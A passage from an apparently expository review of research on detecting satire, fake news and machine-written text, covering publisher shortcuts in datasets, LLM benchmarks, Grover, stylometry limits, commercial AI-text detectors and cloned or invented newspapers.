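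Chhetri and colleagues describe this as a substantial improvement on earlier work, which scored between the mid-70s and low 80s, and credit their larger dataset and more rigorous testing. But they probably mixed up the label numbers. If so, their other 10,000 titles are not deceptive news and are probably easier to tell from satirical headlines than political hoaxes are. The smallest network, TinyBERT, reached 82.4% with only two layers and 4.4 million parameters, so fairly simple patterns of wording must be enough to classify most of these titles. The larger and smaller networks got many of the same titles wrong, which the researchers attribute to ambiguity in the titles.

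### Learning the publisher instead of the satire

Most satire datasets take their labels from the publisher, so a classifier can score well by recognising who published an article. Stöckl (2018), in *Detecting Satire in the News with Machine Learning*, measured this effect in German news. The dataset contains 59,241 regular articles from Reuters, the Austrian agency Pressetext and the newspaper Kleine Zeitung, and 4,627 articles from four satire sites. Stöckl deleted publishers' marks, authors' names and footers, then trained a support vector machine on words and word pairs.

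For the main test, Stöckl set aside a random fifth of the articles, so every publisher in the test also appeared in training. In a second test, Kleine Zeitung and the satire site Die Tagespresse appeared only in the test data. The counts for unseen publishers are calculated from the precision and recall Stöckl reports.

| | Same publishers | Unseen publishers |
|---|---|---|
| Satire missed | 42 of 882 (4.8%) | about 282 of 1,130 (25%) |
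| Regular news wrongly flagged | 11 of 11,892 (0.09%) | about 246 of 3,361 (7.3%) |
| Precision | 0.987 | 0.775 |
| Recall | 0.952 | 0.750 |
| F1 | 0.969 | 0.763 |

The classifier's performance fell by more than the drop in F1 from 0.97 to 0.76 suggests, because satire made up 25% of the second test and only 7% of the first. With 7% satire, the error rates in the second column would give a precision of about 0.43 and an F1 of about 0.55. The share of satire that the classifier missed was five times as high in the second test, but its false-alarm rate was about 80 times as high.

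The same method identified an article's publisher with 98.4% accuracy, even after Stöckl deleted the obvious marks. It also distinguished Pressetext's own reports from press releases that customers had paid for, with 99% accuracy. House style is evidently easy to recognise from words alone. Without Kleine Zeitung, all the regular articles in training came from news agencies, so the classifier had no examples of newspaper writing. This may be another cause of the many false alarms. The experiment held out only one pair of publishers, and another pair might have given a rather different result.

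McHardy and colleagues tried to stop a network from relying on the publisher to detect satire. They collected about 320,000 regular articles from four German-language newspapers and 9,643 articles from 11 satire publications. Their network has a shared part, which turns an article into a list of numbers, and two classifiers that use those numbers. One predicts whether the article is satire, and the other predicts its publisher.

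In adversarial training, the publisher classifier learns to guess as well as it can, while the shared part learns to make that guess harder. The update for the shared part is

θ ← θ − η (∂Jₛ/∂θ − λ ∂Jₚ/∂θ)

where θ stands for its parameters, η is the size of each step, Jₛ is the loss for satire and Jₚ is the loss for the publisher. Ordinary training would lower both losses. The minus sign before λ reverses the direction for the publisher, so the shared part moves towards numbers that reveal less about it. The larger λ is, the more this goal counts relative to detecting satire.

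| Training | Precision, satire | Recall, satire | F1, satire | F1, publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.990 | 0.501 | 0.665 | 0.493 |
| Adversarial, λ = 0.2 | 0.994 | 0.494 | 0.660 | 0.395 |
| Adversarial, λ = 0.7 | 0.850 | 0.425 | 0.566 | 0.000 |

At λ = 0.2, F1 on satire fell by half a point, and the publisher classifier did little better than the 0.378 a program would score by always naming the most common newspaper. At λ = 0.7, F1 on satire fell by ten points. McHardy and colleagues conclude that the two tasks cannot be separated completely because some features help with both.

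One article from the satire site Der Postillon begins with "dpo", a parody of the German news agency dpa. After ordinary training, the network gave most weight to "dpo", which occurs only in that publication. After adversarial training, it ignored "dpo" and favoured the phrase "series of murders". That phrase doesn't identify the publisher, but it is hardly a sign of satire either, since any real report on the case would contain it. A more convincing example is an article about a proposal to let refugees bring their families only if they bring their mothers-in-law too. There, the adversarial network favoured the mention of mothers-in-law.

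The experiment has two weaknesses. The test articles came from the same publications as the training articles, so the experiment does not show that adversarial training helps with unseen publishers, which was the reason for trying it. The ordinary network's numbers also revealed little about the publisher to begin with. A classifier using them named the right publication 55.7% of the time, while always answering "Süddeutsche Zeitung" would have been right 53.9% of the time. Because 97% of the articles came from the four newspapers, these figures are weak evidence of whether the network could tell one satire site from another.

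### Tests of large language models

Large language models contain far more knowledge of the world than the networks above, so they should do better when a joke depends on that knowledge. Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, tested several on Romanian news. They started with 13,873 sentences from satirical and regular outlets, which people had labelled one by one. They also created versions that mix Romanian with English, German, French or Italian. For the hardest test, they generated 715 mixed versions of 50 sentences and kept the 391 that human reviewers accepted.

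The table gives the macro F1 for satirical and factual sentences. A dash means that the researchers did not run the test.

| Model | Romanian | Mixed languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.633 | 0.504 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.713 | 0.596 |
| GPT-5 | – | 0.611 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.681 | 0.581 |
| GPT-6 Sol | – | 0.550 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 0.583 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | – | 0.591 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.499 | 0.361 |
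| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 0.670 | 0.582 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.702 | 0.618 |
| Gemma 4 31B, trained on the task | 0.783 | 0.726 |

Three smaller models adapted to Romanian (RoMistral 7B, RoLlama 3.1 8B and RoGemma 2 9B) scored between 0.41 and 0.62 on the Romanian sentences without training and about 0.73 with it. Llama 3.1 8B also improved with training, to 0.69.

The GPT-6 models did no better than GPT-5 on the mixed sentences. Differences of a few points may be chance, because all 391 items come from the same 50 sentences. Asking Gemma 4 31B to reason step by step raised its score on the mixed sentences by only about one point, while training it on labelled examples raised it by eleven. The training may have taught the model to recognise jokes, but it may also have taught it how people in this project applied the word "satire", or the style of particular outlets.

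Older models tended to mistake factual text for satire. Gemma 3 27B labelled 76% of the factual Romanian sentences as satire, and 98% when a program had translated half of the words at random. On the mixed-language sentences, GPT-5 mini made this mistake in only 26% to 30% of cases.

The test leaves out much of what a reader would use to recognise satire. The dataset replaces the names of people, places and organisations with tags, to stop models from associating particular names with satire. But the story about Mervyn King is not funny without the name King. A single sentence also lacks the headline and the build-up to the joke. The scores reported by Smădu and colleagues are therefore a poor guide to how well GPT-6 Astra would recognise a complete Onion article with the names left in.

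*Deceptive Humor* (2025) reports how well BERT and six related models predicted the level of satire in comments that joke about false claims. Their accuracy was only 37% to 42%, with mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, scoring highest. For example, a comment calling nudity the new "immunity booster" was labelled high satire but predicted to be low. Some of these errors probably reflect problems with the labels, since the comments are synthetic and how satirical a joke is may be a matter of taste.

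*Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (2026) tests how well models explain satire, which is a separate skill from detecting it. It uses 500 articles from The Onion and 500 from The Betoota Advocate, an Australian satire site. Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have to identify each article's target and explain how the satire works. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol do the same for 100 of the Australian articles, and Gemini 3 Flash grades the answers. Since every article is satirical, a model could do well and still mistake real news for satire.

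The wording of the question also affects the answer. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) tests whether DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash label genuine celebrity stories and hard news as real or fake. With only these two labels available, a model that correctly identified a story as satire would still have to label it fake, just as it would a hoax.

### The plane in the Ozark cave

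A satirical story may contain little satirical wording. One example is the false story about a missing plane in the Ozark Mountains, which the Facebook page Branson Area Breaking News published on 23 November 2026. An account on X posted it the next day, and Lead Stories published a fact check on 25 November. The picture of the plane carried an invisible watermark from an OpenAI image tool.

According to the story, the airliner had vanished in 2013 with 212 people on board. Explorers near Branson, Missouri, found it almost intact, with luggage still in the overhead compartments, but there was no trace of the passengers. Investigators were examining the surrounding tunnels, and families who had waited 13 years had new hope.

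The cues from the earlier studies are of little use here. The story has no profanity, slang or long comic quotations. It ends with the plane found but the people still missing. This ending introduces no new names, so Rubin and colleagues' measure of absurdity would not detect it. Burfoot and Baldwin's definition requires ridicule, but the story does not obviously ridicule anyone and reads more like a ghost story.

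The story mentions that the cave's entrances are far too small for a plane, but presents this as one more mystery. A reader familiar with aviation would also know that no airliner with 212 people on board disappeared over Missouri in 2013. Both facts show that the story is false, but only the satire notice on the Facebook page shows that it is satire, and the account on X did not copy that notice.

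## Why the text does not reveal a machine author or a false source

The picture in the story about the Ozark cave came from an AI image tool, and the page that published the story had the name of a news station. Someone might call the story an "imposter" for either reason. The word doesn't distinguish between three questions: whether a machine wrote a text, whether someone has attributed it to a source it did not come from, and whether it is false. A text-only classifier can often recognise machine writing in a full article if it was trained on similar examples. But many machine-written articles are true, and the words alone rarely show who published an article.

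### A machine author, a false source and a false claim

Any answer to one of these questions can go with any answer to the others. Leaving out ordinary news, there are seven combinations:

| Machine-written? | Falsely attributed? | False? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | An accurate weather report that a newspaper generates and publishes under its own name |
| Yes | No | Yes | A real local newspaper's article with a quotation that a language model invented |
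| Yes | Yes | No | A true story that a language model rewrites for an invented newspaper |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A generated anti-vaccine article in the name of The New York Times |
| No | Yes | No | A true report that someone reposts under the name of a better-known newspaper |
| No | Yes | Yes | A propagandist's article on a copy of a newspaper's website |
| No | No | Yes | A long-lived Wikipedia hoax about a Nazi death camp |

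A perfect detector of machine writing would flag the first four items, two of which are true. It would miss two of the four false items and two of the four with a false source.

Fakeddit's imposter category is only about machine authorship, because its two forums openly belong to bots and few of their titles make a claim that could be false.

### How the bots on Reddit write

On SubredditSimulator, which opened in 2015, bots write all the posts, and each bot imitates one forum. They use Markov chains, which choose each word at random according to how often it followed the preceding words in the forum's real posts. If the chain looks back two words, the probability of the word w after the words u and v is

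P(w | u, v) = count(u v w) / count(u v)

where "count" is the number of times those words occur in that order.

Suppose a forum has only two titles, "my cat hates the vacuum" and "astronauts train for the vacuum of space". A chain that starts with "my cat" can continue in only one way until it reaches "the vacuum". One real title ends there and the other continues with "of space", so half of the chain's titles about the cat copy the original exactly, and the other half read "my cat hates the vacuum of space".

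The new title is odd, but a person wrote every three-word sequence in it. A classifier that counts single words or pairs would find nothing unusual. It would have to detect that the beginning and end do not belong together. The title about a bear "getting hit in the cinema rule" probably arose in a similar way. The best text-and-image model by Nakamura and colleagues labelled it satire. The mistake is understandable because satire also combines things that do not belong together.

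SubSimulatorGPT2, which opened in 2019, uses GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. Its creator trained a separate copy of GPT-2 on each forum. GPT-2 also produces text one token at a time, but each probability depends on all the preceding text and not just the last few words:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Its titles therefore tend to stay on one subject, so a sudden change of subject is a less useful clue.

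Fakeddit's posts end in October 2019, a few months after SubSimulatorGPT2 opened, so Markov chains probably wrote most of the imposter category. Nakamura and colleagues link the category's high error rate to recent advances in text generation, such as Grover, which writes realistic news articles. But Grover is far more advanced than a Markov chain, so realistic writing can explain only part of the difficulty.

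Another reason is that the bots imitate many different forums. If M bots post equally often, the probability that an imposter post has the text x is the average over all the bots:

Q(x) = (Q₁(x) + Q₂(x) + … + Q_M(x)) / M

One bot writes about grilled potatoes and another about video games, so the category has no typical subject or vocabulary. Misleading content, by contrast, comes from only three forums with distinctive habits.

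Each bot's style is also rare, because the imposter posts are divided among many bots. Suppose 200 bots wrote Fakeddit's roughly 32,000 imposter posts, about 160 each, and one of them imitates a "true" forum with 100,000 posts. If its imitation is perfect, a title in the forum's style has only a 0.16% chance of coming from the bot, so the best answer is "true". To find many imposter posts, a classifier needs signs of bot writing that hold across all subjects, and an eight-word title seldom contains any. This is consistent with BERT finding only 28% of the imposter posts.

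### Grover as a generator and a detector

A full article offers more evidence than a title. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, a 2026 paper, describes the simplest kind of detector, which calculates the average log-probability that a language model assigns to the words of a text. A high average suggests a machine author, because language models tend to generate probable words.

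In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) used one model, Grover, both to write news and to detect machine-written news. They trained it on 120 gigabytes of articles, including each article's web domain, date, authors, headline and body. Given some of these parts, Grover can generate the others. For example, given a domain, a date and an anti-vaccine headline, it can write the article, invent an author and produce a more suitable headline.

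Paid readers rated 100 articles of each kind. They rated Grover's ordinary news lower than human-written news, but they found propaganda more trustworthy after Grover had rewritten it, with the average rating rising from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3.

For the detection test, Zellers and colleagues trained several programs on 5,000 human-written and 5,000 Grover-written articles, then tested them on 8,000 others. The table shows the results against the largest version of Grover, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Random guessing would be right half the time.

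| Detector | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grover, largest | 1.5 billion | 91.6% |
| Grover, medium | 355 million | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% |
| BERT | 340 million | 68.0% |
| FastText, based on short word sequences | 11 million | 63.8% |

The paper's abstract reports 73% accuracy for the best detector other than Grover, but in the results table no such detector scores above 70.1% against the largest generator.

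Grover's advantage probably comes in part from how it picks words. At each step, it chooses only from the most probable tokens, for instance those that together make up 96% of the probability, while people sometimes choose less probable ones. If each token in a human-written text has a 96% chance of being among those Grover would keep, the chance that all n tokens are among them is 0.96ⁿ. For 500 tokens, this is about one in 700 million, so an article without a single unlikely token almost certainly came from a machine. For an eight-token title, it is 72%, so the absence of unlikely tokens is very weak evidence.

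To use this clue, a detector must estimate which tokens the generator would have excluded. Another copy of Grover can do this more accurately than BERT, because BERT's probabilities differ from the generator's. Training the detector on articles from the right generator also helps. With only 16 to 256 articles by the largest Grover to learn from, a detector did no better than guessing, but adding several thousand articles by the medium version raised its accuracy to about 78%.

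All these figures measure how well a program can tell whether a person or a machine wrote an article. Zellers and colleagues treated human-written articles as real news and Grover's as fake, without checking individual claims. They acknowledge that machines can also write true news and recommend giving detectors the knowledge to assess evidence.

### Style is a poor guide to truth

Honest and dishonest writers may use the same language model. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, tested whether a detector could still tell true text from false. (Stylometry is the analysis of writing style.)

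In one experiment, Grover wrote one-sentence answers to questions about CNN articles. People discarded the nonsensical answers and labelled the others true or false. In one article, Argentina's president calls for dialogue over a tax on grain exports, but Grover attributed the call to one of her opponents. The researchers removed the sentence containing the real answer from each article, so the detector could not compare it with Grover's answer.

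In another experiment, they reversed statements in New York Times articles by deleting "not" or "no" in some places and adding the same number where GPT-2 gave the addition a high probability. For comparison, they also tested how well the detector, the largest version of Grover, could recognise machine writing. They gave it training examples for each task.

| What the detector had to distinguish | Accuracy |
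|---|---|
| Human-written texts from texts by GPT-2 | 94% |
| Human-written articles from articles with one sentence by GPT-2 | 95% |
| Human answers from Grover's answers | 83% |
| Grover's true answers from its false ones | 71% |
| Original articles from articles with ten changes | 65% |
| Original articles from articles with six changes | 65% |
| Original articles from articles with two changes | 53% |

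The two tests on answers are the most comparable, although the human answers were phrases copied from the articles, which may have made them easy to spot. The detector's 71% accuracy on true and false answers also overstates how much it could infer from style, because false answers tended to be longer. A program that measured only length was right 56% of the time, and the detector's accuracy fell to 62% on answers of up to ten words.

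People found the task hard too. One volunteer with the same information as the detector reached an F1 of 0.68, compared with the detector's 0.71. Another, who could consult outside sources, reached 0.84. One would expect outside sources to help, but one person in each condition is weak evidence of how much they do.

A journalist had written nearly every word of the articles with two changes, so there was hardly any machine writing to detect. Even when the researchers highlighted the negations, people recognised only 59% of the altered articles, compared with 91% of the originals.

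People's wording can change when they lie, and some earlier detectors used this. Schuster and colleagues argue that a language model produces true and false sentences in much the same style. A model with more factual information might identify one of Grover's answers as wrong, but it would be using facts, not style.

### Detectors that treat machine writing as false

A classifier may learn to treat machine writing as a sign of fake news if all the machine-written articles in its training data are fake. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, using GossipCop, a collection of real and fake stories. They gave ChatGPT the titles and descriptions of human-written fakes and had it write 4,084 new fake articles. They added these to the human-written ones, trained ten detectors to tell real from fake, and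 tested the detectors on real stories that ChatGPT had paraphrased.

The table gives the share of each kind of article that four of the detectors classified correctly. For the last column, the researchers added paraphrased real stories to the training data.

| Detector | Human, real | Human, fake | ChatGPT, fake | ChatGPT, real | ChatGPT, real, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 81% | 78% | 99.9% | 24% | 91% |
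| BERT-large | 87% | 70% | 99.4% | 53% | 89% |
| DeBERTa-large | 93% | 68% | 99.9% | 38% | 94% |
| ALBERT-large | 93% | 56% | 98.5% | 58% | 94% |

RoBERTa-large detected almost all of ChatGPT's fake articles, but it also labelled 76% of the paraphrased real stories fake. All the ChatGPT articles in its training data were fake, so it had learned to treat ChatGPT's style as a sign that an article was fake. Retraining largely corrected this, and the share of human-written fakes it detected also rose, from 78% to 84%.

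The training labels may not be the whole explanation. *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, another 2023 study, found that detectors caught machine-written fakes more easily than human-written ones even when trained only on human writing. Training only on machine-written fakes made detectors worse at catching human-written ones, so generated articles are a poor substitute for real examples.

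This bias causes more false alarms as honest publishers use AI more. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that 24% of webpages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, after correcting for detection errors. Before retraining, RoBERTa-large would wrongly flag 19% of true articles if people had written them all, and 33% if ChatGPT had written 24% of them.

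### Machine-text detectors in 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors can be very accurate on complete documents. *Synthetic Sources?*, a 2026 study of the sources that AI search engines cite, tested the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human-written texts and 200 recent AI-generated ones, including news articles. Neither made a mistake, but with only 200 human-written texts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, a 2026 comparison of seven detectors, ranked Pangram first and found that Originality.ai caught a high share of AI text but also wrongly flagged more human writing.

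Vendors of AI-text detectors advertise accuracies above 99%, according to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, a 2026 paper that collects their claims. Such figures can become outdated when a new language model appears. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They then trained detectors and set each to flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

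Detectors trained on a given model's rewrites typically caught 99.9% of that model's rewrites. Detectors trained only on the same company's earlier models still caught at least 85% in 18 of 20 cases. The exceptions were GPT-5, with 26.6% of rewrites caught, and Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model from 2026, with 3.8%. These two models differed most from their predecessors in vocabulary, which suggests that the detectors relied heavily on words typical of each company's models.

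Nakajima and Mizuno also compared ways to cover all 23 models at once. Muse-Glimmer was the hardest model for each of them:

| Method | Human-written abstracts flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 separate detectors, any of which can flag a text | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| One detector trained on all 23 models | 0.8% | 33.8% |
| Pangram | 0.02% | 79.8% |

Using more detectors raises the chance of a false alarm. If their errors were independent, 23 detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of texts would together wrongly flag about 21% (1 − 0.99²³). The real figure was lower because the detectors often flagged the same abstracts. Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts, but it missed between 6.5% and 79.8% of the rewrites, depending on the model. A text that Pangram does not flag may therefore still be machine-written. Results may differ for news articles,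 since scientific abstracts are short and follow strict conventions.

#### Mixed writing

Many texts have both a human and a machine author. The detectors Pangram and GPTZero therefore have a "mixed" label, but it is less reliable than their "AI" label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, a 2026 study, tested both detectors on university applications written before ChatGPT. The "AI" label rarely produced a false alarm, but GPTZero's false-alarm rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and low-confidence results as AI use.

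Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram, an AI-text detector, on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 4.0% mixed. As a check, they also ran it on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, and it flagged five (0.1%).

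Some articles combine human and machine writing, which makes them hard to label. Pangram labelled an article in the Calexico Chronicle human-written, although it contained a quotation that appeared to be AI-generated. The person quoted had probably supplied it, and the reporter may not have noticed. Human-written articles also generally kept their "human" label after GPT-4.1 translated them, although the model had generated all the words in the translations.

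#### Machine authorship as a sign of errors

Russell and colleagues fact-checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human-written. They found at least one fabricated or incorrect claim in 41% of the AI-generated articles and 5% of the human-written ones. Machine authorship was therefore a useful warning sign in this collection, but 59% of the AI-generated articles had no such error.

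Human-written articles were also far more common. If these rates hold for the whole collection, AI-generated articles with errors make up 0.052 × 0.41, or 2.1%, of the total, and human-written ones make up 0.909 × 0.05, or 4.5%. Leaving mixed articles aside, removing every AI-generated article would remove only about a third of the articles with errors. The samples were small, so the true share could be quite different.

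Real newspapers published many of the articles flagged for machine writing under their own names, so machine writing was not a sign that a newspaper was an imposter. In a sample of 200 flagged articles, only seven disclosed any use of AI.

### Cloned and invented newspapers

Doppelganger is a Russian influence campaign that the research organisation EU DisinfoLab exposed in 2022. Its operators built websites with the logos and layouts of news outlets such as Der Spiegel, Le Monde and The Guardian, and filled them with articles against Ukraine and Western sanctions. One fake Der Spiegel site had the same name in its address as the real one but ended in .ltd instead of .de.

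A classifier that receives only the text has no access to the article's web address. The text may name a newspaper and a journalist, but anyone can type those names, and Grover can generate them. The attribution is true only if the newspaper published the article.

Writing style can help expose a forgery if it differs from the real newspaper's. Stöckl's classifier nearly always recognised an article's publisher, but that test included no forgeries. A forger can copy a genuine article and change one or two statements, which leaves nearly all of the style authentic. The style was also mostly authentic in the altered New York Times articles that Schuster and colleagues' detector could hardly distinguish from the originals. If the forger copies an article without changes, nothing in the text shows that the source is false.

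Invented newspapers are even harder to identify, because there are no genuine articles to compare them with. In 2024, a website called The Miami Chronicle, created that February, claimed to have delivered Florida news since 1937. It belonged to a group of invented American newspapers with ties to Russia. Another in the group, DC Weekly, used a language model to rewrite stories from real news organisations and published them under invented bylines. Many of these stories were presumably as accurate as the originals. They made the site look like a working newspaper, which helped its operators spread false stories about Ukraine.

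Russell and colleagues found another example, the Argonaut, whose articles were all AI-generated and whose reporters were apparently invented. An excerpt from one article, about how shops must adapt to changing customer needs, could come from any business magazine. Pangram's results led the researchers to look more closely, but the evidence that the reporters were invented came from searching for them online and finding nothing.

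The facts that settle such cases are different for the two kinds of imposter:

| Fact to check | Cloned newspaper | Invented newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Someone other than the newspaper owns it | It is much newer than the newspaper's claimed history |
| Byline | The journalist did not write the article or does not exist | The journalist has no record of work elsewhere |
| Publication record | The real newspaper's archive does not contain the article | The newspaper has no archive from its supposed earlier years |

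A text-only classifier receives none of these records. A large language model may recognize a fake newspaper, but only if the text names it and someone exposed it before the model's training ended.

### How common AI-made falsehoods are

AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of what the British fact-checking charity Full Fact checks, according to its report *What's the harm?* (October 2026). That share includes content in any format and depends on which claims Full Fact chooses to investigate. It is close to Visokay and colleagues' figure of 24% for webpages, but their figure covers AI-generated text whether it is true or false.

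Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* examines 112 cases from January 2025 to March 2026, using a method for assessing harm from a research project published by the University of Westminster Press. Full Fact judged that 94 of the cases (84%) gave people a substantively false or misleading understanding, while the other 18 were inaccurate only in a narrow sense. It also found that 46 of the 112 (41%) had substantial potential to contribute to specific harms, such as fraud, damage to health or violent unrest, and that the other 66 had little or none.

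Full Fact presents the cases as a snapshot, so these percentages may not hold for AI-made falsehoods in general. The report's summary describes the sample as videos, fabricated audio, manipulated images and false statements from chatbots. It does not count text cases separately, but only the chatbot statements are normally text. For the others, a text-only classifier would have at most a caption or transcript to analyze.

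## Why accuracy on one dataset does not carry over to another

A text-only classifier can be almost perfect on one dataset and little better than guessing on another, often because it has learned to recognise where the articles in the first dataset came from. *Detecting Fake News with Capsule Neural Networks* (Goldani, Momtazi and Safabakhsh, 2020) describes the network mentioned earlier, which scored 99.8% on ISOT and 39.5% on LIAR. In a capsule network, groups of artificial neurons pass on vectors instead of single numbers.

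### Why ISOT is so much easier than LIAR

For text alone, the gap is even larger. The network reached 39.5% on LIAR only when it also used a count of the speaker's past PolitiFact ratings. With the speaker's party, state or job instead, its accuracy was between 24.0% and 25.1%. Alonso-Bartolome and Segura-Bedmar cite three text-only networks that scored about 21.7%. The most common rating makes up about 21% of LIAR, so a program that gave every statement that rating would be almost as accurate.

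The number of categories explains part of the gap, since random guessing is right half the time with two equally common categories and a sixth of the time with six. LIAR's ratings are also degrees on a scale, and Goldani and colleagues' network had trouble telling true from mostly true and barely true from false. But LIAR is still hard with fewer categories. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues merged the ratings into broader ones in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024), and GPT-4 without web search had an F1 of only 0.51. They also found that more than a quarter of LIAR's statements may be impossible to assess.

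LIAR statements average 18 tokens and ISOT articles average more than 400 words, but this difference in length matters less than one might expect. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, trained a simple classifier on ISOT's titles alone and got an F1 of 0.93, compared with 0.98 for titles and articles together.

The main difference between LIAR and ISOT is probably the source of their labels. PolitiFact's editors investigated each statement in LIAR. In ISOT, all 21,417 true articles come from Reuters, and the 23,481 fake ones come from websites that fact-checkers had flagged as unreliable. A program can therefore get nearly every ISOT label right by recognising which articles come from Reuters.

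Reuters articles usually open with a dateline such as "WASHINGTON (Reuters) -". Verma found "(Reuters)" in 99.21% of the true articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. A program that labelled an article true whenever it contained "(Reuters)" would be right 99.6% of the time, almost as often as the capsule network.

Removing the name does not solve the problem. Verma used logistic regression, which adds up a learned weight for each word and word pair in an article, to measure how much different clues contribute:

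| What the classifier received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Full text, nothing removed | 0.994 |
| Text without the agency's name or duplicate articles | 0.981 |
| The same, without the 1,000 most telling words | 0.926 |
| The same as the second row, but only 543 training articles | 0.933 |
| Only the dataset's subject label, such as "worldnews" | 1.000 |

The subject label separates true articles from fake ones perfectly because the two groups share no labels. In the text, "said", "factbox" and the names of weekdays suggested a true article, while "video", "featured image" and "getty" suggested a fake one. These words reflect how a news agency and a website prepare their articles, and there are too many such traces to delete one by one.

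One of the capsule network's few errors on ISOT was labelling as true a fake article headlined "Trump Vows To Save America From Curse Of Functional Health Care System". The headline reads like satire, and ISOT has no category for satire.

### How a classifier learns a shortcut

Shortcut learning starts with a dataset where something other than an article's truth predicts its label. On ISOT, a network could keep its loss low either by judging every claim correctly or by recognising Reuters articles. Accurate and inaccurate articles from the same publisher would distinguish the two strategies, but Verma points out that ISOT has no such pairs.

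The network tends to learn easier clues, such as a news agency's style, before harder ones, such as whether the claims are plausible. Once the easier clues make its errors small, it learns little about the harder ones, because items with small errors have little influence on training. If the network initially gives a Reuters article a 0.5 probability of being true, the error is 0.5. Once it recognises the agency's style and gives the article a probability of 0.99, the error is 0.01, so the article has a fiftieth of the influence. Judging plausibility as well would then hardly change the loss.

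The shortcut also works on test articles chosen at random from the same dataset, but it fails when the publisher, topic or year changes. An accurate report from a site that writes "featured image" above its photographs has one of the marks of ISOT's fake articles, and a hoax in the style of a news agency has the marks of the dataset's true articles.

Classifiers can use names, topics and dates as shortcuts. In TruthSeeker2023, a collection of tweets, Thibault and colleagues found that nearly all tweets mentioning politicians are labelled false, and tweets containing words such as "marijuana" or "wealth" are always labelled true. On Twitter16, *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection* (2021) matched the best published results using only the first three digits of each tweet's ID number, which depend on its date.

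Thibault and colleagues looked for such shortcuts by training one simple classifier on the 40 most common words in each dataset and another on dates alone. ISOT failed both checks. LIAR passed the word check, which fits its low scores.

Article length may be another shortcut. In Ax-to-Grind, a collection of Urdu news, fake articles average 117 words and true ones 35. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, on this collection and tested it on another, where both fake and true articles average 160 to 170 words. The network labelled 99.7% of the articles in the second collection fake. When trained on the second collection and tested on Ax-to-Grind, it was 77% accurate. Haroon attributes the failure to length, but cutting the Ax-to-Grind articles to 50 words hardly changed the network's score on that collection. It would have been more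 informative to test the network trained on shortened articles on the second collection.

### Tests on new datasets, topics and publishers

In *Transforming Fake News*, Blackledge and Atapour-Abarghouei trained several classifiers on ISOT and on the Combined Corpus, which has 79,548 articles from a wider range of sources and subjects. They then tested each classifier on both datasets.

| Model | ISOT to ISOT | Combined to Combined | ISOT to Combined | Combined to ISOT |
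|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 97.7% | 96.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| BERT | 99.0% | 98.0% | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| DistilBERT | 98.9% | 98.3% | 67.0% | 77.5% |
| DeBERTa | 99.7% | 98.8% | 69.7% | 73.0% |

Guessing would be right about half the time, so in almost every case the classifiers lost more than half their advantage over guessing. The exact figures are uncertain because other tables in the paper give 71.1% for BERT trained on ISOT and 68.1% for DistilBERT trained on the Combined Corpus.

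The type of error depended on the training data. After training on ISOT, DistilBERT correctly classified 90% of the fake articles in the Combined Corpus but only 45% of the true ones. This would be expected if it had learned that true articles sound like Reuters. After training on the Combined Corpus, it correctly classified 99% of ISOT's true articles but only 51% of its fake ones.

Blackledge and Atapour-Abarghouei suspected that opinion articles were part of the problem. They argue that an opinion is neither true nor false, and that a classifier that associates emotional language with fake news can misclassify honest opinion pieces that use it. They trained DistilBERT to recognise opinion articles, removed those it found from the training data, and retrained the fake news classifiers.

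DeBERTa's accuracy on ISOT rose from 73.0% to 80.8% when it was trained on the Combined Corpus with opinion filtered out. But when it was trained on ISOT articles filtered the same way, its accuracy on the Combined Corpus fell from 69.7% to 67.4%. Of the seven models trained on the Combined Corpus, three improved with filtering and three got worse. Whether the seventh, DistilBERT, improved depends on which of its two unfiltered scores is correct. The opinion filter was 78% accurate and was built with only 50 labelled articles, so these results don't settle whether removing opinion helps.

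#### New topics within ISOT

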